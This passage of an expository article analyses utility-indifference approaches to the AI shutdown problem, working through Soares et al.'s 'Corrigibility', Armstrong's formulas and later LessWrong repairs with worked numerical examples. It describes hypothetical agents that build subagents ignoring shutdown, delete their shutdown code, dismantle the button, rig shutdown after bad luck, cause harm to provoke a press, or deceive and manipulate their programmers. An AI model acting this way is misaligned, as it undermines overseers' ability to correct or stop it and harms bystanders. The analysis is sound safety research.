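| Value if nobody presses the button, $v_N$ | 100 | 100.01 |
| Value under $U_S$ if somebody does, $v_S$ | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction term, $f = v_N - v_S$ | 100 | 1,100.01 |
| Total if somebody presses the button, $v_S + f$ | 100 | 100.01 |

Skipping the code raises the correction term by 1,000.01. Of this, 1,000 cancels the punishment, and the other 0.01 matches the gain under $U_N$. The agent therefore expects to gain 0.01 whether or not anybody presses the button, so it would skip the code even if it were 99% sure of a press.

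Theorem 6 is the general version. If one action beats another by $\varepsilon$ according to $v_N$ and loses to it by $\delta$ according to $v_S$, the agent prefers the first action, however small $\varepsilon$ and however large $\delta$ is.

If somebody then presses the button, the agent shuts itself down, as Theorem 3 guarantees. It is now acting on $U_S$ and would stop the machines too, but it has left itself no way to do so.

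The correction causes this by adjusting to the agent's actions. Suppose the designers had fixed it at 100 instead. Skipping the code would then score 100.01 without a press and −900 with one, so the agent would write the code unless it thought the chance of a press was below about 1 in 100,000. But a fixed correction brings back the earlier problem with fixed rewards. An agent that skipped the code would lose about 1,000 units from a press, so it would try hard to prevent one.

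This is also why it made no difference whether the greenhouse AI's designers gave shutting down a utility of 3 or 300. $U_S$ has no influence on the agent's first action, so multiplying it by 100 doesn't change that action, and neither does making a punishment in it 100 times as severe.

Theorem 6 doesn't show that the agent will go out of its way to destroy its shutdown behaviour. If the stop code cost nothing, the agent would have no preference either way. If machines that halt on command were also easier to repair, it would write the code for that reason. But Soares and colleagues expect the choice to come up again each time the agent acquires hardware, starts a new process or rewrites its own source code, and each time even the slightest inconvenience is enough to tip it the wrong way. (They add that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, though it has a drawback of its own.)

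### Two requirements in conflict

The agent's choice follows from its designers' last requirement, that it maximise $U_N$ except where the other requirements apply, rather than from an error in the formula. The formula meets this requirement by making the agent behave exactly like a $U_N$ maximiser until it observes a press. A true $U_N$ maximiser would take the extra 0.01 however badly the action scored under $U_S$. But the designers also required the agent to build subagents and successors only if these obey shutdown commands. An agent acting purely on $U_N$ can't meet that requirement when doing so means giving up some $U_N$.

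So the requirements need rewording, and Soares and colleagues don't know how. They ask how much time and effort an agent should be willing to spend on preserving its shutdown behaviour. An agent willing to spend none behaves as in the machinery example. An agent willing to do whatever it takes might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down if asked. The right amount is somewhere in between, and choosing it means setting an exchange rate between $U_N$ and $U_S$. The two functions don't determine that rate, because the scale of each is arbitrary.

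The designers could put the punishment into $U_N$ instead of $U_S$, so that the agent loses utility for building machines without a stop code even if nobody ever presses the button. With a big enough punishment, the agent in the example would write the code. But the paper rejects such penalties at the outset, because the agent would look for an arrangement of machinery that the penalty doesn't cover.

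Arbital describes the same flaw, which it credits to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein. It concerns the formula with the offset $\theta$, which is the value of the best plan for normal work minus the value of the best plan for suspending. The article treats the minus sign as a warning, citing the rule "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". Because the offset subtracts the value of shutdown, it grows as shutdown gets worse.

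The Corrigibility paper then considers which value of $\theta$ an AI that makes a series of decisions should use when it reasons about its own future. With the earlier figures of 100 for normal work and 5 for suspending, $\theta$ is 95. Suppose the AI foresees that the value of normal work may fall to 60. If it evaluates that future with today's offset, a button press will be worth 40 more than continuing to work, so it wants its future self to get the button pressed. But its future self will have recalculated the offset as 55 and will be indifferent to the button. The AI therefore disagrees with its future self's preferences, and if it can rewrite itself, it may change them.

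The alternative is to build the recalculated offsets into the utility function from the start. The AI then agrees with its future self, but it no longer has a reason to avoid damaging its ability to suspend. Suppose deleting the shutdown function would turn a press from an outcome worth 5 into a disaster worth −995. The offset would rise from 95 to 1,095, keeping the total at 100. The AI acts as though normal work were its entire utility function, and Arbital concludes that a self-modifying AI will not retain a shutdown function.

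That conclusion goes beyond Theorem 6, which shows only that the agent won't give up any utility to keep the function. With these figures, deletion leaves the total at exactly 100, so the AI has no reason to delete anything. But the function's code takes up memory and running time, so an AI that is rewriting itself to be more efficient will often gain slightly by leaving it out.

### A coin and a small arm

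A coin toss illustrates the other objection. The agent will observe whether somebody has pressed the shutdown button and how a fair coin has landed. Under $U_N$, heads is worth 10 and tails is worth 0. The agent can't influence the coin, but it can either watch the toss or build a tiny arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

If the agent merely watches, an unpressed button carries no information about the coin, and the plan scores

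$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5.$$

If the agent builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. Given an unpressed button, the probability of heads is therefore 1, and the plan scores

$$1 \times 10 + 0 \times 0 = 10.$$

So the agent builds the arm, although the coin is as likely to land tails as it was before.

The full formula, which includes the cases where the arm presses the button, gives the same result. Half the time the coin lands heads and the agent gets 10. The other half, it lands tails, the arm presses the button, and the agent gets $v_S$ from shutting down plus a correction of $10 - v_S$, which is 10 again. The correction is supposed to make up for what the agent loses through a press. Here the agent loses nothing, because the coin had already landed tails, but the correction is as large as if the press had kept it from getting the 10 for heads.

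This repeats the example of the chess robot's calendar. It is also the same plan that the LessWrong critic wrongly thought would work against Armstrong's filter, except that it uses an arm instead of a killer.

Despite appearances, Theorem 4 does not rule out this behavior. The theorem measures losses under $U_N$ only over the cases where nobody presses the button, and the arm raises the average in those cases from 5 to 10. Suppose building the arm reduces $U_N$ by 4, leaving 6 on heads and −4 on tails. The true average under $U_N$ falls from 5 to 1, but the agent still prefers the plan to watching because the plan scores 6.

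Long odds make the behaviour more extreme. Suppose the greenhouse AI expects 10 tonnes of tomatoes from a normal day. It could instead try a fertiliser that brings 30 tonnes one time in twenty and otherwise kills the plants by noon, which yields 1.5 tonnes on average. But if the AI also builds an arm that presses the button when the plants die, the plan scores 30. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent like this could take wild gambles and have itself shut down in all but the best outcomes.

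### Harm on purpose, and good news

An agent that wants to be shut down after bad luck becomes dangerous when it can't reach the button. People will press the button if they see the agent doing something terrible, so the agent can get the same effect as the arm by committing itself to destructive acts after any disappointment. The greenhouse AI might set its pumps to flood the house next door if the fertiliser fails. It would score this plan at 30 tonnes too, and the neighbours would be flooded nineteen times in twenty.

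The agent causes harm here for a different reason than in Theorem 2, where it alarmed people because its designers had set the reward for shutting down too high. The correction term removes that incentive. Here the agent values a press and no press equally, and gains only from the link between a press and bad luck. It has to set up that link in advance, because once it has seen the dead plants, a correction calculated for that history would make a press worth no more than carrying on, and the flood would gain it nothing.

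The agent can also have an incentive to prevent a press. Suppose somebody has already built an arm that presses the button on heads. An unpressed button then means tails, so the agent scores 0 if it leaves the arm in place and 5 if it removes it. It therefore removes the arm.

This matters more when $U_N$ contains a mistake. Suppose the greenhouse AI's utility is the weight shown on a scale, and the scale jams on half of all days and shows 30 tonnes instead of 10. A jammed scale is excellent news according to $U_N$, but it would also make the owners press the button. The only days without a press are then the days when the scale works, so the AI scores 10. If it could convince the owners that a reading of 30 was normal, the jammed days would count too, and its score would be the average, 20. Soares and colleagues make the stronger claim that an agent that expects people to shut it down after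 very good news has an incentive "to modify the programmers".

### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues compare the arm to the behaviour that evidential decision theory recommends. Under that theory, an agent should choose the action that would be the best news about the world, judged by the probability of each outcome conditional on the action. Under causal decision theory, the agent should consider what its action would bring about. In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow describes the contrast as one between improving the world and giving oneself good news about it.

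The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor has forecast that the player will take only that box, and nothing if it has forecast that the player will take both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box has a conditional expectation of $990,000, against $11,000 for taking both, so evidential decision theory recommends taking one. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the contents of the opaque box are already fixed and taking both adds $1,000 in either case.

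In *Causal decision theory*, Lewis (1988) favors taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and calls the evidential approach "an irrational policy of managing the news", the phrase that Soares and colleagues borrow. Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem, but far fewer people, if any, would think that pressing a button on tails is a good way to get heads.

Soares and colleagues signal that the comparison is loose by writing only that the behaviour "seems reminiscent" of evidential decision theory. An evidential decision theorist that maximised plain $U_N$ would have no reason to build the arm, because building it is not evidence of heads, and would expect a utility of 5 whether or not it built the arm. The agent in the paper also conditions on the button staying unpressed, which is conclusive evidence of heads once the arm is in place.

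Making the agent a causal decision theorist would not help either, because it is not making a mistake by the standards of $U$. The arm does cause it to receive 10 after the coin lands tails, since that is the value the formula assigns. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, a less formal post explaining the paper, likewise stresses that the paper's results follow straightforwardly from maximising expected utility and need no special ideas about agents. A repair would have to change the conditional expectation inside the correction term, because that is where the fault is.

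Arbital describes another scheme that has the same problem without a correction term. The AI always gives the normal function a weight of 0.75 and the suspending function a weight of 0.25, however likely a press is. This solves the machinery example. Writing the stop code scores 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 0 = 75, while skipping it scores about −175, so the AI writes it. But suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. The AI can seize the button and commit to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. It then plans as though the chance of a hit had fallen to 25%, the fixed weight on a press. Including $U_S$ in the AI's objective therefore doesn't stop it from managing the news.

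### The paper's verdict

Soares and colleagues think managing the news may be fixable by replacing the conditional reasoning with counterfactual reasoning, but they leave the details to future work. Readers on LessWrong proposed a similar repair that same October. In the coin example, the agent would calculate what a toss that landed tails would have been worth if nobody had pressed the button, which is still nothing.

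Utility indifference works by compensating the agent for whatever it would lose if the shutdown button were pressed. The same compensation also covers losses the agent causes by damaging its own ability to shut down. *Corrigibility* raises the possibility that no simple combination of $U_N$ and $U_S$ of this form would meet all five requirements, but it does not prove this, since its theorems concern one particular correction term.

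The designers would still have to write $U_S$ even if they had a perfect way of combining the two functions. Besides half-finished buildings, Soares and colleagues discuss dangerous materials. A shutdown policy that requires the agent to dispose of these materials before shutting down gives it a task to carry out after the button press, and it may do so in a way that satisfies the wording but that nobody wanted. Bostrom calls this "perverse instantiation".

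"Corrigibility" also considers giving up utility maximisation altogether, but offers no alternative framework. It predicts that in any framework it will be hard to remove an intelligent agent's incentive to deceive programmers whose goals differ from its own. The paper says that a solution to the shutdown problem "does not yet exist", and the abstract that MIRI printed in its release notice calls the problem "wide-open".

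## Armstrong's companion paper and whether the objections apply to his version

Soares and colleagues rejected a formula of their own, which they call a variation on Armstrong's technique. For the technique itself, they cite "Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents", which Armstrong wrote alone for the same workshop, rather than his 2010 report. Whether their objections apply to his version depends on how much his formula differs from theirs.

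Armstrong's paper is mainly about agents that learn their values from their programmers while they work, much as a child does. Such an agent already has some values when it starts learning, and it can predict how people will answer its questions, so it may steer its learning towards values that suit the ones it has. It could ask someone who is tired, or word a question ambiguously. It could also exploit the trolley problem, a pair of formally similar puzzles about killing one person with a train. People react differently to pulling a lever that diverts the train and to pushing the victim in front of it, so an agent that generalises from simple cases could present whichever version gets the answer it wants. At the extreme, it could take over the communication channel and answer its own questions. Armstrong calls this motivated value selection.

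### Cake or Death

Armstrong's main example is named after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent is unsure whether it should bake people cakes or kill them, and gives each view a probability of 0.5. Each cake is worth 1 on the first view, and each death is worth 1 on the second. The agent can either bake one cake or kill three people. It can also ask its programmers first, and their answer will convince it completely.

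Suppose the agent judges every outcome by its present, undecided values. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, there is an even chance that it will end up baking one cake and an even chance that it will cause three deaths, so asking scores

$$0.5 \times (0.5 \times 1) + 0.5 \times (0.5 \times 3) = 1.$$

The agent therefore doesn't ask.

The mistake is that the agent still gives the cake only half its value in the world where the programmers have told it that cake is right. If it used the values it would hold after hearing their answer, asking would score 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and it would ask. Armstrong calls this the naive problem. He warns that designers could easily make the same mistake in a model where it is harder to spot, because it comes from a small change in one probability term.

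Correcting the mistake leaves a harder problem. Suppose the agent has worked out that the programmers would say "cake". Asking now leads to one cake, worth 1, while staying undecided leads to three deaths, still worth 1.5, so the agent would rather not ask. If it could instead make three cakes but cause only one death, it would give up some utility to get the answer.

Armstrong bases his remedy on a rule from probability. Someone who expects, on average, that tomorrow's evidence will raise their confidence in a claim should already be more confident today. Armstrong's version for values, "conservation of expected ethics", says that no action can change the agent's average forecast of how probable each view will seem to it later. An agent that was sure it would hear "cake" would already value cake, so it would gain nothing by keeping quiet.

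Armstrong then finds a case where the rule isn't enough. The agent will be able to make either three of the easy option or one of the hard option, and it will learn whether cake or death is the easy one before it acts. While it is unsure whether cake or death is right, it plans to make whichever is easy, for an expected score of 1.5. If a reliable source tells it that the hard option is the right one, it will make one of that instead, for a score of 1. The agent would therefore prefer not to hear this, even though cake and death each keep a probability of 0.5, which satisfies the rule. Armstrong therefore extends the rule to the agent's values given any fact, such as "cake is easy".

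He knew of no earlier statement of the extended rule. He also didn't know how to build an agent that obeys it, and suspected it might be too strong to be useful. He offered indifference as a "more rough and ready" substitute.

### Compensation for a change of values

Armstrong says he developed indifference as an alternative to making an AI believe that nobody would ever press its off button, which people had occasionally suggested. He worried about false beliefs and also thought that "nobody will ever press the button" was hard to define in basic terms, so he altered the AI's values instead. The designers then had to define only the random event in the wire. He later realised that a modified version would let an agent change its utility function without caring about the change.

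Armstrong had published the modified version in a LessWrong post, *Proper value learning through indifference*, by June 2014, about four months before MIRI released "Corrigibility". The post starts with a donor who gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation and thinks that a pound given to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. The donor can switch to Oxfam without loss if somebody else gives £9 to the malaria charity, because the £10 for Oxfam makes up for the missing £1. An AI is easier to compensate because its designers can give it utility directly.

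In the workshop paper, the agent maximises an overall function $U$, which begins as an ordinary utility function, $u$. A signal tells it to adopt another function, $v$, and passes through a random device that almost always lets it through. Armstrong writes $u \to v$ for the signal getting through and $u \to u$ for the device blocking it, in which case the agent keeps $u$ permanently. (The 2014 post suggests a chance of 1 in $10^{100}$ for a block.) When the signal gets through, $U$ becomes

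$$v - E[v \mid u \to v] + E[u \mid u \to u] + C,$$

where $C$ collects the constants from earlier changes.

Suppose the greenhouse AI expects to grow 10 tonnes of tomatoes if it carries on, and its owners want to switch it to flowers, of which it expects to grow 300 blooms. After the switch, $U$ is the number of blooms minus 300 plus 10. This has an expected value of 10, the same as the AI expected from tomatoes. The constants don't affect its later choices, so it then grows as many flowers as it can.

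A reader of the 2014 post asked what would stop an AI from manipulating its programmers into giving it an easier goal. The subtracted term does that. If the greenhouse AI could talk its owners into a goal worth 5,000 units, the rule would take away 5,000 instead of 300, and the AI would again expect 10. (For the subtraction to make sense, the agent must not be able to produce unlimited utility.)

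Armstrong proves three lemmas about an agent that is about to change its values.

- If it can choose which function it will get next, at no cost or gain to $u$, it is indifferent between them.
- If it can make $v$ easier or harder to satisfy without affecting $u$, it is indifferent to doing so.
- If it can either raise $u$ now or raise it by a different amount after the change, it picks the larger amount, as though no change were coming.

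The third lemma leads to strange planning. Suppose the greenhouse AI can pick 6 tonnes of tomatoes today or 10 tonnes next week, and knows that the owners will switch it to flowers on Wednesday. It waits for the 10 tonnes, but by next week it no longer cares about tomatoes, and they rot. Armstrong wanted this lemma because it shows that the agent doesn't plan strategically around the change. Together with the other two, it gives his theorem that the agent acts purely on $u$ before the change and purely on $v$ afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change.

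This falls short of the rule in the first half of the paper. Under that rule, an agent that was sure to be told "cake" tomorrow would already be baking, while the indifferent agent keeps acting on its old values until the signal arrives. When a reader raised this under the 2014 post, Armstrong agreed and said he had settled for an agent that doesn't care about changes to its values because he couldn't guarantee one that anticipates them.

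Other readers worried that an agent this indifferent to changes in its values would let a saboteur or an accident alter them. One imagined an AI that was short of memory and replaced its utility function with one that took up less space. Armstrong answered that the agent receives compensation only for changes made in the way its designers have specified, such as through certain conversations with certain people. Any other change would be an ordinary loss under $U$, and the agent would resist it. But he had no formula for choosing the permitted changes, and if the designers choose the wrong ones, the agent will change its values badly. He also didn't claim to have solved the problem of self-trust. To calculate the subtracted term, the agent has to judge how well its future self will pursue $v$, so the Löbian obstacle applies here too.

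### The coin and the arm

Armstrong's rule looks very like the one that Soares and colleagues tested. With $u$ as normal operation and $v$ as shutdown, the two are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Armstrong: } & v + E[u \mid u \to u] - E[v \mid u \to v],\\
\text{Soares and colleagues: } & U_S + E[U_N \mid \text{not Press}\,; a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{Press}\,; a_1].
\end{aligned}$$

The two versions use different conditions. The agent in the joint paper compares days when somebody presses the button with days when nobody does, while Armstrong's agent compares a signal that gets through with the same signal blocked.

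That difference defeats the coin trick, in which the agent builds an arm to press the button on tails because an unpressed button then guarantees heads. If an agent with Armstrong's rule builds the arm and the coin lands tails, the arm sends a signal down the wire. The device may pass it or block it, but the coin has landed tails either way, and tails is worth 0 under $u$. The compensation is therefore 0, and the plan scores

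$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5,$$

the same as watching the toss. Armstrong had made this argument in 2010, about the lottery.

The workshop paper includes a simpler version of the original filter that makes the point clearer. It pairs every world where the signal gets through with a twin that is identical except that the device blocked the signal, and gives the first world its twin's utility. The twin of a world with tails also has tails, so the agent gains nothing from the arm.

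Giving each result of the coin its own correction would not have been enough to fix Soares and colleagues' formula. The correction for tails would have needed the expected value of $U_N$ given tails and an unpressed button, a combination that never occurs once the arm is in place. Armstrong's device supplies the missing case because, very rarely, the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button, and the agent carries on anyway.

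Armstrong summarises the agent's behaviour by saying that it picks the action $a$ with the highest $E[u \mid a, u \to u]$. This agrees with the update rule only if $u \to u$ means that the device is set to block any signal that might come, since conditioning on that setting doesn't change the probability of heads. If $u \to u$ instead means that a signal was sent and the device blocked it, the trick works in reverse. An arm that presses the button on heads would score 10, because only heads would produce a signal to block. The update rule gives that plan a score of 5, since the agent gets 10 on heads and 0 on tails, when there is no signal.

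This assumes that the agent can't tamper with the device. Suppose it could rig the device to block signals on heads and pass them on tails, then have somebody press the button before the toss. A blocked signal would now mean heads, so the worlds with tails would receive a compensation of 10. The plan would score 10 instead of 5, which gives the agent good reason to tamper. Armstrong's version therefore leaves some incentive to manage the news, but confines it to the device, which the designers then have to protect.

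Armstrong's agent also takes some bad bets. Suppose the owners are certain to send the signal, and somebody offers the greenhouse AI a bet in which it wins 1 tonne of tomatoes if the device blocks the signal and loses 1,000 tonnes if the signal gets through. The AI will almost certainly lose, but it accepts because it ranks its plans by what happens if the device blocks the signal. Soares and colleagues note that Armstrong's version makes agents act as if they had incorrect beliefs and so take bad gambles. This fault is narrower than the one in their own formula, which lets an agent treat any gamble as a sure win by having itself shut down after a loss, because Armstrong's agent misjudges only bets that depend on the signal.

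Armstrong concedes that the agent will give up anything it may value in the future for a tiny gain according to its present values. He calls this "a feature of the setup, not a bug", because indifference requires it, but adds that it may still be undesirable.

### Which paper is right about successors

The other objection was that an agent would give up nothing to make sure that the machines it builds obey the shutdown button. Armstrong's name is on both papers, but they contradict each other on this point. Soares and colleagues write that Armstrong's version "averts this particular failure mode", and cite his workshop paper. In that paper, Armstrong lists the problem among the issues that the joint paper had raised with indifference. A footnote explains that the agent might have no motive to preserve the machinery that updates its values, or might create subagents without it. He thinks "a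 small tweak" may resolve this, but doesn't describe one.

The construction project shows which is right. Let $u$ value the finished building at 100, with another 0.01 for skipping the code that makes the machines stop. Let $v$ value a clean shutdown at 0 and machines that keep running at −1,000. If the signal gets through, the agent expects

$$E[v \mid u \to v] - E[v \mid u \to v] + E[u \mid u \to u] = E[u \mid u \to u],$$

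which is 100 with the stop code and 100.01 without it. The −1,000 appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. The agent skips the code, exactly as it does under the joint paper's formula.

Armstrong's second lemma already contained this result, since building machines that ignore a shutdown command is one way of making $v$ harder to satisfy. Armstrong counts the result as a success because it stops the agent from preparing for its next set of values at the expense of its present ones. But if $v$ is the goal of shutting down safely, the designers want the agent to prepare for it.

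The code that carries out the change of values is no safer. Suppose the agent could save 0.01 by deleting it. A signal would then arrive and have no effect, and the agent would carry on with $u$, much as it would after a blocked signal. The owners would be equally alarmed in either case. So the agent loses nothing by the deletion and gains 0.01. It would fight anyone who tried to replace $u$ in an unauthorised way, but deleting the update code leaves $u$ untouched. (Armstrong notes that a blocked change and a permanently fixed $u$ may not be quite equivalent when other agents are involved, since they might treat the two cases differently.)

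The 2010 filter has the same weakness, although it has no second utility function. Suppose the AI in the detonator example could run a backup in another building, beyond the reach of the explosives, and that this raised the chance of a successful defection from 80% to 81% when the wire blocks the signal. Defecting at once would then score 81 instead of 80, so the AI would build the backup. Blowing up the first building would no longer stop it. The filter subtracts whatever the backup is worth after an explosion, so the AI wouldn't build one purely as insurance, but it also wouldn't give up anything to avoid having one.

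Armstrong concedes that an indifferent AI may dismantle the button for raw materials, which is the same failure in hardware. He makes this concession in the paper that Soares and colleagues cite for the claim that his version avoids the problem.

Arbital reports Yudkowsky and Fallenstein's argument against a formula that Armstrong never wrote, and leaves open whether the argument applies to his own. They objected to subtracting the shutdown utility. Both of Armstrong's formulas subtract the expected utility of the case where the signal gets through, so the argument applies to them as well. Armstrong was still describing the problem in 2017, when he wrote in *Learning values versus indifference* that an indifferent AI has no incentive to manipulate the process by which it learns values, "but also no incentive to preserve it".

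### Where the claim may have come from

Armstrong did once have a rule that avoids the problem. The 2014 post begins with a different formula, which follows the charity example literally and measures the whole compensation by the agent's old values:

$$v + E[u \mid u \to u] - E[u \mid u \to v].$$

(The post now shows the final formula in both places, but the surrounding explanation shows what the first one was.) The last term subtracts the expected value of $u$ after the change, not that of $v$, so nothing cancels the agent's losses under $v$. Suppose an unfinished building is worth nothing under $u$. If the signal gets through, the construction agent's options then score as follows.

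| | Write the stop code | Skip it |
|---|---|---|
| First rule | 0 + 100 − 0 = 100 | −1,000 + 100.01 − 0 = −899.99 |
| Final rule | 100 | 100.01 |

Under the first rule, the agent writes the code unless it thinks a signal is extremely unlikely.

Armstrong abandoned this rule because it isn't indifferent. He considers a $v$ that is $u$ with 10 subtracted from every outcome. The change wouldn't affect the agent's behaviour, so the two expectations are equal and cancel. This leaves the agent 10 units worse off, so it resists the change. If $v$ is $u$ plus 10, the agent will sacrifice up to 10 units to bring the change about. In the construction example, if the designers happened to assign 50 to a clean shutdown instead of 0, the agent would expect 150 from a shutdown and 100 from finishing the building, so it would try to get the button pressed.

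So the first rule protects successors, but it brings back the problem of rewards that are too small or too large. Subtracting the expected value of $v$ fixes that problem but also removes the agent's reason to look after anything to which $v$ assigns value. The "small tweak" that Armstrong hoped for would have to fix the rewards without removing that reason.

The joint paper's claim probably doesn't refer to the first rule, because Armstrong had replaced that rule within the same post, months earlier. A simpler explanation is that the sentence ended up next to the wrong objection. According to the sentence, Armstrong's version avoids a failure, but the agent still acts on what look like false beliefs and takes bad gambles. That accurately describes how his version handles managing the news. In the printed paper, the sentence ends the section on successors, directly before the section on managing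 the news.

There is a little evidence that the authors noticed the second problem late. Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2014), told a reader in *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)* that it had taken them "a little while" to notice managing the news in their first version. If they added or moved that section during revision, they could easily have left the sentence behind. This is a guess, but if the sentence is read as referring to managing the news, the two papers no longer disagree and both match the formulas.

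## The repair proposed in October 2014 and the blackmail objection

Soares and colleagues had suggested that counterfactual reasoning might stop an agent from managing the news. Two readers worked out a way to do this in the comments on the LessWrong post that introduced the paper. One, Karl, changed the correction term, and the other, who had no connection with MIRI, extended the change to cover machinery that ignores the button.

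### Compensation based on what the agent saw

The paper's correction gives the agent the average value of $U_N$ over the cases where nobody presses the button, however badly its own case has gone. Karl's correction gives it the most it could still have got under $U_N$ after exactly what it has just observed:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N(a_1, o, a_2) & \text{if } o \text{ is not in Press},\\ U_S(a_1, o, a_2) - \max_b U_S(a_1, o, b) + \max_b U_N(a_1, o, b) & \text{if } o \text{ is in Press.}\end{cases}$$

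Here $b$ runs over the second actions open to the agent. (Karl's comment has the two cases the wrong way round.)

If the arm presses the button after tails, the agent could have got at most 0 by carrying on. Building the arm therefore scores 5, the same as watching the toss, as it did under Armstrong's rule.

A LessWrong reader who rediscovered this rule more than ten years later explained it with a man called Bob. Bob is travelling to Tower Bridge in London and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. If somebody presses a button, his destination changes to St Paul's Cathedral. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral when that happens, his reward goes up by £10 to make up for the longer journey. Bob therefore has no reason to interfere with the button, but he also won't spend an extra minute on a route that passes near both places.

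Karl's rule therefore solves only one of the paper's two problems. It subtracts the best value available under $U_S$, so the 1,000 units the construction agent would lose by leaving its machines running still cancel out.

### Counting both utility functions

The second reader wanted the agent to care about $U_S$ before anyone pressed the button. The first attempt added the average value of $U_S$ over the pressed cases to the agent's utility in the unpressed ones. Karl pointed out that the agent would now manage the news for both the pressed and the unpressed cases, by influencing when people pressed the button. Suppose the brakes on the machines fail on half of all days, and a shutdown is worth −1,000 on those days and 0 on the others, so that the average over the pressed cases is −500. The agent could raise this average to 0 by keeping people away from the button whenever the brakes had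 failed.

The two readers' ideas fit together in a simpler formula, which adds the best value attainable under the other utility function for the same observation:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N(a_1, o, a_2) + \max_b U_S(a_1, o, b) & \text{if } o \text{ is not in Press},\\ U_S(a_1, o, a_2) + \max_b U_N(a_1, o, b) & \text{if } o \text{ is in Press.}\end{cases}$$

The added term doesn't depend on $a_2$, so the agent still works normally if nobody presses the button and shuts down if somebody does. Either way, it gets the best available $U_N$ plus the best available $U_S$. If shutting down is worth 3, the coin agent expects 13 after heads and 3 after tails, or 8 on average, with or without the arm.

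The construction agent's options now score as follows.

| | Write the stop code | Skip it |
|---|---|---|
| Best value under $U_N$ | 100 | 100.01 |
| Best value under $U_S$ | 0 | −1,000 |
| Total, whether or not anyone presses the button | 100 | −899.99 |

The agent writes the code even if it is certain that nobody will press the button. It would give up far more than 0.01 to do so.

The reader's general version gives $U_S$ a weight of $p$ and $U_N$ a weight of $1-p$, so the agent plans as though it had a fixed chance $p$ of having to shut down. Karl's rule is the limit as $p$ approaches zero. Arbital's scheme with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 also fixes the chance of a press, but it evaluates $U_N$ only over the unpressed cases, which is why its agent could try to wish away an asteroid. The new formula evaluates both functions on the same day, including the asteroid.

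The repair doesn't protect the button itself. Another reader imagined programmers who press it with a remote-controlled robotic arm, and an AI that dismantles the arm to make paperclips. Soares replied that Theorem 6 already described this problem. It remains after the repair because an AI without the arm can still shut itself down as cleanly as before, but won't find out that anyone wants it to. The designers could penalize dismantling the arm in $U_S$, where the penalty would no longer cancel, but they would also have to anticipate every other way the AI could lose the signal.

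### Setting the button by hand

Soares liked the idea and rewrote it with a causal intervention:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N(a_1, o, a_2) + E[U_S \mid do(\text{Press})\,; a_1] & \text{if } o \text{ is not in Press},\\ U_S(a_1, o, a_2) + E[U_N \mid do(\text{not Press})\,; a_1] & \text{if } o \text{ is in Press.}\end{cases}$$

The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Conditioning on an unpressed button means considering only the cases where nobody pressed it, including whatever tends to accompany them. Writing $do(\text{not Press})$ means imagining that the button is set to "unpressed" from outside, with everything that happened earlier left unchanged. A falling barometer is evidence of a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause one. Similarly, setting the button to "unpressed" by hand leaves the coin with an even chance of tails.

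Soares dropped the weights because doubling the weight on $U_S$ relative to $U_N$ has the same effect as doubling $U_S$, a point he connected with the "Loudness" report. The formula seemed to him to meet all the paper's requirements, but he suspected that it too had undesirable properties "lurking somewhere" and asked whether anyone could find flaws in it. He added that MIRI had found something similar a little earlier but had not yet written it up.

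The coin example shows one hole. Soares later specified that the agent works out the imagined case from its beliefs before the observation, when the coin could still land either way. If the arm presses the button after tails, the agent therefore gets 3 for shutting down and 5 for the average toss, although it has already seen tails. The plan with the arm scores

$$0.5 \times (10 + 3) + 0.5 \times (3 + 5) = 10.5,$$

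against 8 for watching. The agent still builds the arm, though it gains only 2.5 instead of the 5 it gained under the paper's formula. To close this hole, the agent has to change the state of the button and keep the rest of what it saw, as the readers' version does.

### The deal

A commenter found a different flaw by asking what it means to suppose that an observation is not in Press. Press is a list of observations, so perhaps the agent should imagine that whoever wrote the list chose differently. The commenter then described a deal and called it "Benja's blackmail", presumably after Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote the paper.

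Suppose the owners are certain to press the button. A stranger asks the agent to give up 1 unit of $U_N$ now, and promises 2 units in return if the observation is not in Press. The agent will never receive the 2 units, so it should refuse.

Soares tried to make the question precise by splitting each observation into $P$, which records whether the button counts as pressed, and $R$, which contains everything else the agent sees, including people physically pressing the button. The intervention changes only $P$, so the agent can imagine a world where the owners have pushed the button down but $P$ is "not Press".

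The agent's answer depends on the wording of the promise. If the stranger will pay when the owners leave the physical button alone, the agent gets nothing even in the imagined world, where the owners still press it. If the stranger will pay when $P$ is "not Press", the agent does get paid there:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{payment depends on the physical button: } & E[U_N \mid do(P = \text{not Press})] = -1,\\
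\text{payment depends on } P\text{: } & E[U_N \mid do(P = \text{not Press})] = -1 + 2 = +1.
\end{aligned}$$

Refusing is worth 0 in both cases, and $U_S$ is the same whatever the agent decides. So the agent refuses the first deal and accepts the second, which is certain to lose it 1 unit. Soares conceded, "Yep, it's blackmailable."

The commenter allowed that "blackmail" isn't quite the right word, since the stranger doesn't threaten anything. The agent values a world that will never exist, so people can get real payments out of it by promising it rewards in that world. Soares thought one could try to make the agent act as though nobody could observe $P$ or respond to it, but he called this "horribly hacky" and expected it to be very difficult. The commenter considered forbidding deals that exist only because of some feature of the agent's algorithm, but found this too rigid.

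Armstrong's version has much the same weakness, because his agent misjudges bets on the device in the wire. Fallenstein made this point in a post that MIRI's *Forum digest* summarises.

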